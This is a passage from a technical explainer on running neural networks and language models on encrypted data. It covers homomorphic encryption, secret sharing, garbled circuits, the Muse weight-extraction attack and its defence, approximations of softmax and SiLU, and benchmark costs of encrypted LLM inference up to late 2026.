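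Squaring also limits the depth of the network. Ten squarings in a row turn 2 into a number with 309 digits, so the weights have to keep the values small throughout. The provider also has to train a new network that uses squaring, possibly with a loss of accuracy, instead of encrypting the inputs to an existing ReLU network. *CryptoDL* (2017) trained networks with low-degree polynomials that approximate ReLU and other common activation functions, and reached 99.52% accuracy on the same digits. *Low Latency Privacy Preserving Inference* (Brutzkus, Elisha and Gilad-Bachrach, 2018) cut the waiting time by more than a factor of ten and ran wider networks.

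### Gazelle and garbled circuits

Gazelle uses homomorphic encryption for the linear layers and a different technique for ReLU, so it doesn't need to replace ReLU with a polynomial. The user's computer (the client) has the secret key, and the provider's computer (the server) has the weights. The two computers exchange messages after every linear layer.

Secret sharing, which many MPC protocols use to split a number into shares, links the two techniques. In the simplest kind, the shares add up to the number under some modulus. With a modulus of 100, for instance, 7 could become 62 and 45, which add up to 107 and wrap to 7. Either share alone could belong to any number from 0 to 99.

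One pair of layers in Gazelle works like this:

1. The client encrypts its input and sends it to the server, which computes the linear layer on the ciphertext.
2. The server adds a random number to each encrypted result and sends the ciphertext back. The client decrypts it and sees only masked values. Client and server now each have one share of every result.
3. They run a garbled circuit, which adds the shares together, applies ReLU and splits the output into new shares.
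4. The client encrypts its new shares and sends them to the server, which adds its own under encryption. The server now has an ordinary ciphertext of the layer's output and can start on the next linear layer.

Step 4 produces a fresh ciphertext with little noise. The exchange therefore achieves the same result as bootstrapping with much less computation, and the noise no longer depends on the number of layers.

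Andrew Yao's garbled circuits, from the 1980s, let two parties compute any digital circuit on their combined inputs. For every wire in the circuit, the server picks two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1. For a gate that computes A AND B, it encrypts the correct output label for each of the four input combinations, using the two matching input labels as keys. Then it shuffles the four entries and sends them to the client. The client has one label for A and one for B, so it can decrypt exactly one entry. This entry gives it the output label, which it uses at the next gate without knowing whether the label means 0 or 1. To get the labels for its own inputs, the client uses oblivious transfer, a protocol in which it receives one of two labels and the server can't tell which.

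Garbling involves little computation but a lot of data, because the server has to send a table for most gates and can't use any table twice. In Gazelle's measurements, 10,000 ReLUs required 71 megabytes, or about 7 kilobytes each. The number of ReLUs grows in proportion to the number of values in a layer, so the total stays manageable. The number of multiplications in a linear layer grows roughly with the square of its size, so garbling them all would require far more data.

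On the network that took CryptoNets 297.5 seconds, Gazelle took 0.03 seconds and exchanged 0.5 megabytes. The gap is smaller for large batches, because at that speed Gazelle would process about 120,000 images an hour, roughly twice CryptoNets' rate. That network also used squaring, which Gazelle can handle without garbled circuits. A larger network that uses ReLU and sorts small colour photographs into ten classes took 12.9 seconds and exchanged 1,236 megabytes. Both machines were at the same Amazon site, where transfers are fast. On a home connection of 100 megabits per second, the transfer alone would take about 100 seconds.

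Gazelle hides the client's image from the server and the server's weights from the client, provided both are semi-honest. The client still learns the number of layers and the size of each, unless the server pads them, which takes extra computation.

*Delphi* (Mishra, Lehmkuhl and colleagues, 2020) moves most of the heavy computation to a preparation phase, before the client has an input. Suppose a weight is 3. In advance, the client picks a random 5 and the server picks a random 4. Using homomorphic encryption, the client obtains 3 × 5 − 4 = 11 without learning the 3 or the 4. When its real input, 7, arrives, the client sends 7 − 5 = 2, and the server computes 3 × 2 + 4 = 10. The shares 11 and 10 add up to 21, which is 3 × 7. The server does only ordinary arithmetic while the client waits. In practice, all the arithmetic is done modulo a fixed number, so the 2 reveals nothing about the 7.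 Delphi also includes a planner that looks for networks in which polynomials that take less computation can replace some of the ReLUs without losing much accuracy. Together these changes made predictions 22 times faster than in the best earlier system.

### Multiplying two shared numbers

In all these protocols, the server knows one of the two numbers in each multiplication. In the attention step of a language model, both numbers depend on the prompt, so neither party may see either of them. Parties who have only shares can still add numbers, because each can add its own shares. To multiply, they can use a method that Donald Beaver published in 1991. It requires a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c. The parties hold shares of all three numbers, but neither party knows the numbers themselves.

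Say the hidden numbers are x = 7 and y = 6, with a modulus of 100:

| | Value | Client's share | Server's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 7 | 62 | 45 |
| y | 6 | 81 | 25 |
| a | 2 | 90 | 12 |
| b | 4 | 33 | 71 |
| c = ab | 8 | 51 | 57 |

Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y. The client gets 72 and 48, and the server gets 33 and 54. They exchange these results and add them up, so both learn that x − a = 5 and y − b = 2. Neither learns x or y, because the random values a and b mask them.

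Since x is a + 5 and y is b + 2, their product is ab + 5b + 2a + 10. Each party can compute its share of this on its own, with one of them adding the 10:

- The client computes 51 + 5 × 33 + 2 × 90 + 10 = 406, which wraps to 6.
- The server computes 57 + 5 × 71 + 2 × 12 = 436, which wraps to 36.

The shares add up to 42, which is 7 × 6. The parties then discard the triple, because if they used a again to mask another number, the difference between the two masked values would equal the difference between the secrets.

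Real systems store fractions multiplied by a scale factor, as CKKS does. After each multiplication, the parties run another short protocol to bring the scale back down, as Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) explain in *EncFormer*.

### What interaction costs

Beaver's method requires the parties to exchange messages for every multiplication. Multiplications that don't depend on each other can share an exchange, but a deep network still needs many. If a model needs 1,000 exchanges and each round trip takes 50 milliseconds, the parties spend 50 seconds waiting on the network, however fast their processors are.

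They also have to transfer a lot of data. MiniONN, an earlier system that relied on triples, exchanged 9.3 gigabytes to classify one colour photograph, while Gazelle needed 1.2 gigabytes with the same network.

The client and server can make the triples themselves with homomorphic encryption, as in MiniONN, or get them from a third party, which is faster. A third party who made the triple above would know that a is 2. If the client or the server told them that x − a is 5, they could work out that x is 7. The protection then depends on the third party not colluding with anyone. Fan and colleagues count such assumptions among the drawbacks of MPC, along with the traffic and the need for the client or several servers to take part throughout the computation. With FHE alone, the client can send its encrypted prompt and do nothing until the answer arrives.

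### Muse: a client who cheats

Gazelle, Delphi and many similar protocols assume that the client follows the rules. In 2021, Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues showed in *Muse* that a client who breaks the rules can learn the provider's weights. Providers have good reason to worry about this, because some of a service's many clients may be anonymous or work for a competitor.

The attack exploits the shares that the client holds between layers. Suppose a unit's weighted sum is −3, which ReLU would normally turn into 0. The client can add 100 to its share before entering it into the garbled circuit. The circuit then applies ReLU to 97, which leaves it unchanged, and the client subtracts 100 from its share of the output. The next layer receives −3, as if there had been no ReLU. Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues explain in their conference slides on *MUSE* that activation functions make it difficult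 to infer weights from a network's answers. Once the client can switch them off, it only has to solve linear equations, which is much easier.

The attack needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best method that uses only a model's ordinary answers. It recovered the weights exactly instead of approximately and worked on much deeper networks. The protocols' security proofs still held because they covered only semi-honest clients.

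The defence, also called Muse, attaches an authentication code to each of the client's shares from the linear layers. A client who alters a share can't produce the matching code. Muse gives the client the labels it needs for the garbled circuit only if its input passes the check. Compared with a similar semi-honest protocol, the phase after the client submits its input is 1.7 to 2.2 times slower and exchanges 1.4 times as much data. Most of the overhead is in the preparation phase, which according to the slides requires about 20 times as much communication as in Delphi. Muse still assumes that the server is semi-honest.

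A client that uses only FHE never receives an intermediate share that it could alter, so it can't carry out this attack, but it can still try to infer the weights from ordinary answers.

### From image classifiers to language models

Transformers are harder to run this way than image networks. They are larger, and their non-linear functions are harder to compute on shares than ReLU, which is among the simplest. A transformer usually has a smoother activation function, such as GELU. It also needs softmax, which involves exponentials and a division, and layer normalisation, which rescales each vector and requires a square root. *Iron* (2022) began work on this problem for a client with a private input and a server with a private model. It used homomorphic encryption for matrix multiplication and special protocols for the three non-linear functions.

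*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) ran LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, under MPC. It kept the prompt and the weights secret and took about five minutes to produce one token, so a 300-token answer would take about 25 hours. It was about twice as fast as the best earlier system and, unlike that system, kept the original model's accuracy without further training.

Later work concentrated on cutting communication. BOLT (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combines homomorphic encryption with MPC. BumbleBee (2025) needs about a tenth of BOLT's communication and takes about eight minutes per token to run LLaMA-7B on ordinary processors. *Breaking the Layer Barrier* (2025) attributes much of the traffic to converting values between ciphertexts and shares. It merges neighbouring linear operations to reduce these conversions, which cuts communication to 1/21 of BOLT's.

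EncFormer (2026) makes each conversion cheaper. A CKKS slot can hold a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part, but earlier hybrid systems transferred only the real part. Zhu and colleagues use both parts, which halves the data per conversion. They report these average improvements over three earlier systems:

| Compared with | Less communication while the model runs | Less total time |
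|---|---|---|
| BOLT | 30.4 times | 9.8 times |
| BumbleBee | 2.6 times | 2.1 times |
| *Breaking the Layer Barrier* | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |

EncFormer was also 1.9 to 3.5 times faster than two FHE-only systems on BERT-base, a model that can classify text. BERT-base has 12 layers and roughly a hundred million weights, and the largest model in the study has 24 layers, so the results are weak evidence of how EncFormer would perform on a chatbot with billions of weights. The tests also assume semi-honest parties.

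Protection against malicious parties has become faster too. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) splits the work among three parties and keeps it secure even if one of them deviates from the protocol. After preparation, it ran BERT and GPT-2 about as fast as BOLT and BumbleBee, which assume that every party follows the protocol.

### Small models today

For small models, FHE alone is now fast enough for some uses. Google's HEIR compiler turns a trained model into one that runs on encrypted data. Google published four example models in August 2026, and *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026) gave a franker account of their speed the following month.

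The fastest example is a three-layer network that uses 82 numbers about a credit card payment to predict whether it is fraudulent. On a single processor thread, the network takes about 2 seconds on encrypted data and about 0.5 milliseconds on unencrypted data, a 4,000-fold slowdown. The first linear layer takes 1.2 of the 2 seconds, so even the operations that suit FHE are slow. The encrypted version also loses about two bits of precision.

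This example is close to a best case. All the inputs fit in one CKKS ciphertext, and the network is shallow enough to finish without bootstrapping. The 2 seconds also do not include network delays, the server's one-time processing of the model, or the time a new user needs to make and upload evaluation keys.

The other three models need 60 to 90 gigabytes of memory and take much longer on one thread:

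- A detector of unusual network activity takes 30 seconds.
- A recommendation model, which its developers adapted for homomorphic encryption, takes 5 minutes.
- A ten-layer network that listens for a spoken trigger word takes 20 minutes.

Graphics processors (GPUs) speed up encrypted computation considerably because they can work on many parts of a ciphertext at once. Kun reports that colleagues ran the recommendation model in about 500 milliseconds on a single GPU similar to Nvidia's H100. The same model takes 10 milliseconds unencrypted, so encryption makes it about 50 times slower. This comparison somewhat understates the slowdown, since the unencrypted model ran on an ordinary processor. Kun thinks the times for some small problems could be called reasonable by a generous standard.

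Apple has used homomorphic encryption on iPhones since iOS 18 in 2024, for tasks that need even less computation. Its Enhanced Visual Search identifies landmarks in photos. A model on the phone turns part of the unencrypted picture into a vector, which the phone encrypts with BFV. Apple's server compares the encrypted vector with vectors for known landmarks and returns encrypted scores that only the phone can decrypt. The comparison is a set of weighted sums, so the server doesn't have to compute an activation function under encryption. Another feature, Live Caller ID Lookup, lets a phone look up who is calling without revealing the caller's number to the server.

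## Running a language model under encryption, from 2022

THE-X, an early system for running transformers on encrypted data (2022), still needed the client's help during the computation. NEXUS (2024) was the first design in which the operator could do all the work with FHE alone, but only its parts had been tested. Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out in *MOAI* (2026) that NEXUS's published times are sums of separate benchmarks and omit the conversions between them. THOR, an FHE-only system that followed NEXUS, ran a complete BERT-base on 128 tokens. In *EncryptedLLM* (2025), de Castro, Escudero and colleagues ran one pass of GPT-2, a small model that generates text. By 2026, several groups had run Llama models with seven or eight billion weights.

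### One prompt's path through a layer

The user's computer splits the prompt into tokens, looks up each token's embedding and encrypts the resulting vectors, so it needs a copy of the model's embedding table. Fan and colleagues use a prompt of 128 tokens with Llama-3-8B, which represents each token by 4,096 numbers. That makes 524,288 numbers, enough to fill 16 ciphertexts with 32,768 slots each.

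The operator then runs 32 layers. In each layer, the computation goes like this:

1. Normalisation divides each token's vector by the root mean square of its entries, so that values stay at a similar size from layer to layer.
2. Three weight matrices turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. Loosely, a token's key describes what it contains, and its query describes what would be relevant to it. The operator also multiplies queries and keys by known numbers that depend on the token's position.
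3. Each query is paired with the key of every token up to that point. The operator multiplies the two entry by entry and adds up the products to get a score. It does this separately for 32 attention heads, which each use 128 of the 4,096 numbers.
4. Softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
5. The operator uses these weights to add up the values. Another weight matrix mixes the results from the different heads, and the operator adds the outcome to the vector that entered the layer.
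6. After a second normalisation, the feed-forward block makes two expanded versions of each vector, with 14,336 numbers each. It applies the activation function SiLU to one version, multiplies it by the other and shrinks the product back to 4,096 numbers. The operator adds this to the vector from step 5.

Additions, multiplications and rotations are enough for the matrix products. Normalisation, softmax and SiLU need polynomials.

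### Two kinds of matrix multiplication

When the operator multiplies an encrypted matrix by the model's weights, it knows the weights, so the product is plaintext-by-ciphertext. In attention, the queries, keys, softmax weights and values are all encrypted, so multiplying them is ciphertext-by-ciphertext.

Multiplying two encrypted matrices, as attention does, takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted matrix by known weights. Each multiplication of two ciphertexts requires a key switch. In tests reported in *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), it took about 3 to 4.6 times as long as multiplying a ciphertext by known numbers, depending on the level. The operator can also rearrange known weights directly, but rearranging an encrypted matrix takes rotations, each with its own key switch. The number of query-key scores also grows with the square of the prompt's length, from 16,384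 per head for 128 tokens to almost 16.8 million for 4,096 tokens.

A product with four inputs shows how free rearrangement saves rotations in the diagonal method. Suppose the weight matrix has the rows (1, 2, 0, 1), (0, 1, 3, 1), (2, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 2), and the encrypted vector is (1, 2, 3, 4). The operator multiplies each diagonal of the matrix by a rotated copy of the vector:

| Diagonal of the weights | Encrypted vector, rotated | Product |
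|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 4) | (1, 2, 3, 8) |
| (2, 3, 1, 1) | (2, 3, 4, 1) | (4, 9, 4, 1) |
| (0, 1, 2, 1) | (3, 4, 1, 2) | (0, 4, 2, 2) |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 1, 2, 3) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |

The products add up to (9, 15, 9, 11), which is the right answer, and the operator has used three rotations.

A technique called baby-step giant-step needs only two rotations. The operator shifts the last two diagonals by two places in advance, to (2, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 0). It multiplies them by (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 3, 4, 1), which it already has, and adds the results to get (2, 2, 4, 4). Rotating this by two places gives (4, 4, 2, 2), the sum of the last two products in the table. With 4,096 inputs, the technique needs 126 rotations instead of 4,095.

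### How packing decides the number of rotations

Encrypted systems differ most in how they arrange a matrix in ciphertexts. Zhang and colleagues use column packing, in which each ciphertext holds one entry of every token's vector, so multiplying by weights takes no rotations, as in CryptoNets.

Attention scores work out neatly too. Suppose two tokens have the queries (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the keys (5, 6) and (7, 8). In column packing, the query ciphertexts are (1, 3) and (2, 4), and the key ciphertexts are (5, 7) and (6, 8). The operator multiplies matching ciphertexts and adds the products:

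(1, 3) × (5, 7) + (2, 4) × (6, 8) = (17, 53).

These are the scores of each token with itself. Rotating the key ciphertexts by one place first gives the scores of each token with the other one:

(1, 3) × (7, 5) + (2, 4) × (8, 6) = (23, 39).

The first token's scores, 17 and 23, are now in the first slots of two different ciphertexts. Softmax has to add up a function of these scores, which the operator can do by adding the ciphertexts, again without rotating anything. Multiplying the softmax weights by the values returns the data to column packing for the next step.

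In BERT-base, this design needs 9,648 rotations for all the matrix products, while THOR needs 2.3 times as many and NEXUS 22.9 times as many. The design also saves 2,448 rotations in softmax and normalisation. But a column for 128 tokens fills only 128 of the 32,768 slots, so the design is efficient only if 256 inputs share each ciphertext. Lim and colleagues consider this a strong assumption, because either one user must submit many prompts at once or several users must share a key.

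Packing also affects the weights, which the operator has to encode as polynomials even though they aren't encrypted. When Fan and colleagues adapted THOR's packing to Llama-3-8B, each layer needed 425,984 encoded pieces of weights, and preparing them took 64% of the time spent on matrix products. Their own packing lets the operator reuse an encoded piece with several ciphertexts.

For the largest weight matrices, Park and colleagues write the numbers directly into a polynomial's coefficients instead of using slots. Fast software for ordinary matrices can then do most of the computation. However, switching between coefficients and slots uses up levels.

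### Turning SiLU and normalisation into polynomials

SiLU multiplies its input by a smooth step that rises from 0 to 1, and GELU, its counterpart in BERT, has almost the same shape. Normalisation requires the inverse square root, 1/√x. For each of these functions, designers choose an interval and a maximum error, then look for the lowest-degree polynomial that stays within that error across the interval.

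The number of ciphertext-by-ciphertext multiplications needed to evaluate a polynomial grows roughly with the square root of its degree. In Fan and colleagues' system, the polynomials that approximate SiLU with a maximum error of 2⁻¹², or about 0.0002, have an average degree of 64. The average is 251 for the inverse square root in each layer's first normalisation, because 1/√x rises steeply near zero.

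The error often doesn't need to be that small. The same researchers added random errors to the functions in an unencrypted model to see how much error it could tolerate. They then allowed an error of about 0.02 for SiLU, which cut its average degree to 23 and left the model's predictions about as good as before.

Systems that combine FHE with MPC can use much simpler polynomials. GELU(x) is close to 0 when x is very negative and close to x when x is large and positive, so *CryptoGen* (2026), for example, needs a polynomial only between −3.2 and 3.2, where degree 4 is enough. Choosing between 0, the polynomial and x requires comparing a hidden number with a threshold, which is much harder with FHE alone.

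### Softmax by repeated squaring

Softmax replaces each score x with eˣ and divides it by the sum of eˣ over all scores. Large scores make eˣ enormous, so ordinary software first subtracts the largest score from all of them, which doesn't change softmax's output. Finding the largest of many encrypted scores takes a long series of comparisons, so encrypted systems usually subtract a fixed number instead, chosen in advance to exceed any score the model is likely to produce.

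That still leaves a wide range of negative numbers. A method by Cho and colleagues, which both the Llama systems above use, shrinks the range first and restores it afterwards. Suppose the scores are 0 and −4:

1. The operator divides them by 4, which gives 0 and −1. A polynomial for eˣ turns these into 1 and 0.368. It has to be accurate only on a short interval.
2. The operator squares both numbers and divides them by their sum, which gives 0.881 and 0.119. This is the softmax of 0 and −2.
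3. Squaring and dividing once more gives 0.982 and 0.018, the softmax of 0 and −4.

Each round doubles the range. For each division, the operator multiplies by the inverse square root of the sum and then squares the result. Each row of scores has only one sum, so computing the inverse square root involves far fewer ciphertexts.

Park and colleagues measured the scores in Llama closely enough to use two rounds and a polynomial of degree 15 for eˣ. Their main computation takes 8 levels instead of the original method's 13. The inverse square root needs a polynomial P of degree 128, but the ciphertexts it works on are mostly empty. They write P as U² + V² − m, where U and V have half the degree and m is a constant, and compute U and V in parallel in the unused slots. Splitting U and V the same way reduces the work further.

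Newton's method is another way to do the division. It finds 1/a by repeatedly replacing a guess g with g(2 − ag). For a = 4, a first guess of 0.2 becomes 0.24, then 0.2496, then 0.2499994. *CGF-Softmax* (2026) reformulates softmax to need neither the division nor the largest score. Its accuracy is close to that of exact softmax on image models and one language model.

A method that works on a small model can fail on a larger one. Yu and colleagues tested the softmax methods of NEXUS and the 2025 version of MOAI on the scores that occur in Llama-3-8B. MOAI's typical error was far larger than the correct outputs, which lie between 0 and 1, because its approximation of eˣ did not scale down the inputs. THOR's method, which also uses repeated squaring, was accurate to about 15 bits.

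### Outliers

The operator applies the same polynomial to every slot, so one extreme value widens the interval for all of them. The polynomial degree needed for a given accuracy can grow in proportion to the interval's width. Large values also make bootstrapping less precise, because it is designed for numbers between −1 and 1. The operator can scale values down beforehand and back up afterwards, but scaling up also enlarges the error.

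Language models regularly produce such outliers. In Llama-2-7B, Park and colleagues found inputs to normalisation as large as 2,244. They combined two remedies from research on compressing ordinary models, neither of which requires retraining.

The first deals with tokens that attract a large share of attention whatever the text is about. When certain special tokens first appear in an input, the model produces values that can exceed 1,000. Park and colleagues put such tokens in front of every prompt, so that the spikes occur there and the values for later tokens stay in a normal range. The extra tokens don't depend on what the user writes, so the operator can compute their keys and values once, unencrypted, and use them for everyone. Adding these tokens reduced the largest normalisation input from 2,244 to 7.65, and the largest SiLU input from 23 to 11.

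The second remedy rotates the vector to shrink the few entries that are large for almost every token. This is a rotation in space, not a movement of entries between slots. One such rotation turns (10, 0, 0, 0) into (5, 5, 5, 5), which has the same length but half the maximum. The operator builds the rotation into one weight matrix and its inverse into the next, so the model's output stays the same and most of the work happens before any prompt arrives.

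The table shows the largest outputs of three weight matrices in each layer. For the first two, the remedies work best together, while for the values, rotation alone does slightly better:

| Weight matrix | Original | Added tokens | Rotation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the feed-forward block | 310.56 | 12.14 | 14.86 | 1.92 |
| End of attention | 10.12 | 9.91 | 1.14 | 1.08 |
| Values | 5.89 | 5.88 | 4.60 | 4.74 |

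The intervals still come from sample texts, and an unusual prompt could push a value outside them. The operator would not notice, because it sees only ciphertext. Fan and colleagues compared two collections of text and found that activations generally had the same range in both, although some layers differed. They widened every interval by 20% to be safe. Both collections are general English text, so the comparison provides little evidence about the ranges for source code or for prompts written to cause failures.

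### Choosing the next token

After the last layer, a final weight matrix produces an encrypted score for every token in the vocabulary. The simplest way to continue is to send these scores to the user's computer, which decrypts them, picks a token, encrypts its embedding and sends that back. The user's computer has to stay connected and repeat this for each token of the answer.

Otherwise, the operator has to choose a token without seeing the scores. NEXUS picks the token with the highest score, which takes many encrypted comparisons and always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Chatbots usually pick at random instead, and newer methods can do this under encryption by comparing a random number with running totals of the probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the running totals are 0.5, 0.8 and 1. A random number of 0.6 falls between the first two totals,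 so it selects the second token. Lim, who developed one such method, Hyperion, reports with colleagues that it takes much less computation than finding the highest score.

The choice can be an encrypted list with a 1 for the selected token and a 0 for every other token. Multiplying this list by the embedding table gives the encrypted input for the next run. The operator can't tell when the model selects the token that ends the answer, so the operator would presumably have to generate a fixed number of tokens each time.

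### An encrypted key-value cache

The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change when the model adds a new token. Ordinary services store them in a key-value cache, so each new token requires computing only one new query, key and value. Early FHE systems were designed to process a whole prompt at once and had no efficient way to add to an encrypted cache.

With a cache, the operator works on one vector at a time. In Llama-3-8B, that vector has 4,096 numbers, which fill only an eighth of a ciphertext. *Cachemir*, the system by Yu and colleagues, fills the rest with seven more copies of the vector, shifted so that one multiplication covers eight diagonals of the weight matrix. It interleaves the copies so that an ordinary rotation moves all eight correctly. Multiplying the vector by a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix then takes 52 rotations, compared with 252 for the diagonal method without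 the copies, even with baby steps and giant steps.

The keys in the cache are interleaved as well. In a small ciphertext with eight slots, two keys with four entries each look like this:

(a₀, b₀, a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, a₃, b₃).

When only the first key is stored, every second slot is empty. The model's next key arrives as (0, b₀, 0, b₁, 0, b₂, 0, b₃), and the operator can store it with a single addition. In the full-size system, eight keys share a ciphertext. The values are arranged differently, across many ciphertexts, so that the weighted sum comes out in the right format for the next step.

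For 1,024 tokens, the encrypted cache takes up about 17 gigabytes, and the encoded weights take up hundreds of gigabytes. *CryptoGen* also reuses an encrypted cache, but uses MPC for the non-linear functions. In 2026, Lim and colleagues still listed text generation without the user's participation as an open problem, because it requires a cache, token selection and an embedding step that all work under encryption in one system.

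### Encrypting only part of the prompt

In a model that generates text, each token takes information only from earlier tokens. Park and colleagues therefore encrypt only the last 128 tokens of a 4,096-token prompt. The operator reads the first 3,968 tokens and processes them without encryption. That computation doesn't depend on the encrypted tokens, so the resulting cache can stay unencrypted.

The operator then processes the last 128 tokens under encryption. About 97% of their scores involve a public token's key, so they need only plaintext-by-ciphertext products, which take less computation than products of two ciphertexts. The scores between two secret tokens form a 128-by-128 block.

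In their conference slides, Park and colleagues give the example of a user looking for a tea house in Taipei. The user discusses the type of place without encryption and encrypts only the message saying which street they will be near and when. This protects the user's whereabouts but not the subject of the conversation. The user also has to decide what is sensitive and put it last, since every token after the first secret one, including the model's reply, depends on the secret and has to stay encrypted.

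### Changing the model to suit the encryption

Some designers replace the functions that are hard to compute. Powerformer uses powers and linear functions in place of softmax and normalisation in BERT-base. *PowerSoftmax* describes a similar form of attention that is stable in training and easy to approximate with polynomials. Such a model runs faster under encryption, but a provider can't simply encrypt the model it already has. Powerformer has to be trained again to imitate the original, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes the approach harder to apply to other transformers.

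A state-space model replaces attention with a fixed-size state that passes from token to token. Each token multiplies the state by one number and adds another, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. But applying 2,048 updates in a row would take about 2,048 levels. *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) solves this by combining the updates before applying them. For example, doubling the state and adding 1, then tripling it and adding 4, is the same as multiplying it by 6 and adding 7. The operator can combine neighbouring updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 11 rounds for 2,048 updates.

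The system handles the non-linear functions with MPC, so the client has to take part in the computation. It ran a 12-layer model on documents of 2,048 tokens, with accuracy close to that of the unencrypted model after fine-tuning. The model is a version of Mamba-2, so a provider with a transformer would have to switch to a different kind of model to use the system.

### Which systems run the original model

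Reports of an "encrypted language model" can therefore describe quite different achievements. *SoK*, a survey published in May 2026 by Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, reviewed 20 systems that run language models with CKKS. It calls a system model-preserving if the system runs a standard model without retraining or replacing any part of it, and keeps the whole prompt encrypted. Only 20% of the implementations qualified. Powerformer doesn't qualify because its model is retrained, and a system that encrypts only the last 128 tokens doesn't qualify because most of the prompt is public. Fan and colleagues' system, which came out in September, appears to qualify, since it encrypts all 128 tokens and its rotations of the activations don't change the model's output.

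Al Badawi and colleagues conclude that model-preserving approximations keep accuracy high for models ranging from BERT-Tiny to Llama-3-8B. The results for individual systems mostly agree. Several are reported as perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 6 means that the model's predictions were roughly as uncertain as a choice among six equally likely tokens.

| Source | Model | Measure | Original | With approximations |
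|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Perplexity | 5.49 | 5.49 |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Perplexity | 6.13 | 6.13 |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Perplexity per word | 8.83 | 8.83 |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Recognising paraphrases | 71.32% | 71.57% |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Perplexity | 12.67 | 12.79 |

The rows use different texts and settings, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable. Park and colleagues got their numbers from an unencrypted simulation that adds errors like those of CKKS. It showed no loss at 12 bits of precision, but at 9 bits Llama-3-8B's perplexity rose to 6.33. Fan and colleagues tested their polynomials without encryption on 1,016 tokens. Their only reported result under encryption is that three runs on a single prompt all produced the expected next token.

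Accuracy figures from encrypted runs come mainly from much smaller models. In *ELLMo*, Guzelhan, Daksha and colleagues (2026) simplified softmax and normalisation in BERT-Tiny, and accuracy fell by between 0 and 1.5% on three language tasks. The evidence for larger models is weaker, especially for long answers, where one wrong token can change everything that follows.

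## What encrypted inference costs, and how fast the cost has fallen

Encrypted language models became more than ten times faster between 2025 and late 2026, mostly through better software. The fastest public system now produces about two tokens a second. Without encryption, the same model runs at roughly 70 times that speed for a single user, and it can serve many users at once on the same hardware, so the difference in price is much larger.

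The model first processes all the prompt's tokens together and produces the first token of the answer, a stage called prefill. It then generates the remaining tokens one at a time. Many published running times cover only prefill, so they don't show how long a complete answer would take.

### Where the time goes

*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that plans how to divide an encrypted computation among several GPUs. Bootstrapping, the slowest single operation, took 31.8 milliseconds on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU introduced in 2020, and 18.8 milliseconds on its successor, the H100. Normalisation and softmax need several bootstraps that must run one after another. In Llama-3-8B, these sequences of bootstraps and the large matrix products in attention largely determine how long inference takes.

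Key switching is slow partly because the GPU has to read a large evaluation key from memory each time. An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading a 300-megabyte rotation key takes about 0.09 milliseconds, and one matrix product can need more than a hundred rotations.

The RTX 5090, a gaming card, can do about three times as many integer operations per second as an H100, but it reads memory only about half as fast. The H100 is still faster on BERT-Base, taking 15.0 seconds compared with 17.8 for the RTX 5090. You et al. trace most of this lead to the steps that read evaluation keys and encoded weights from memory.

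Encoded weights also take up a lot of memory. Llama-3-8B's eight billion weights occupy about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts the memory needed to run the model under encryption at 112 terabytes, because packing repeats the weights many times and each encoded number becomes a long list of remainders. The paper's system, also called Cerium, shrinks the encoded weights more than a hundredfold without losing information.

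The compression uses the repetition in a vector to store fewer values. In the earlier example with two slots and a scale of 64, the vector (3, 2) became the polynomial 160 + 23X − 23X³. With the same settings, (3, 3) becomes the constant 192. Software usually stores a polynomial as its values at many points, because this makes multiplication fast. The constant 192 has the same value at every point, so one copy is enough. Vectors that repeat a longer pattern also produce repeated values, provided the pattern's length is a power of two.

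Even after compression, the weights don't fit in GPU memory. Cerium keeps the evaluation keys there, typically 10 to 50 gigabytes, and copies in each layer's weights shortly before using them.

Starting tasks on the GPU takes time too. A single homomorphic operation consists of tasks that each take 5 to 10 microseconds, so a simple program spends much of its time launching them and moving intermediate results in and out of memory. Cerium's compiler merges small tasks into larger ones, which makes programs 2.87 times faster on average.

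Adding GPUs gives a limited speedup because they have to exchange data during the computation. Eight H100s complete one bootstrap in 11.5 milliseconds, only 1.6 times faster than a single H100. On RTX 4090 gaming cards, which have slower connections, TurboFHE's planner doesn't split a bootstrap across GPUs. Giving each GPU its own bootstraps is usually better, but the chains of dependent steps in softmax and normalisation limit how many can run at the same time.

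### Results from 2025 and 2026

The table lists results for prefill and for generating text. The last row is for Bel-0, a research preview that the Belgian start-up Belfort released on 30 November 2026.

| Task | Hardware | System | Date | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, 128 tokens | One A100 | THOR | 2025 | 602 s |
| BERT-Base, 128 tokens | One A100 | TurboFHE | November 2026 | 24.6 s |
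| Llama-3-8B, prefill of 128 tokens | Eight H100s | Cerium, early version | 2025 | 295 s |
| Llama-3-8B, prefill of 128 tokens | Eight H100s | TurboFHE | November 2026 | 25.3 s |
| Llama-2-7B, each further token | Eight RTX 4090s | Park and colleagues | January 2026 | 33 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B, each further token | Eight B200s | Bel-0 | November 2026 | 0.5–0.6 s |

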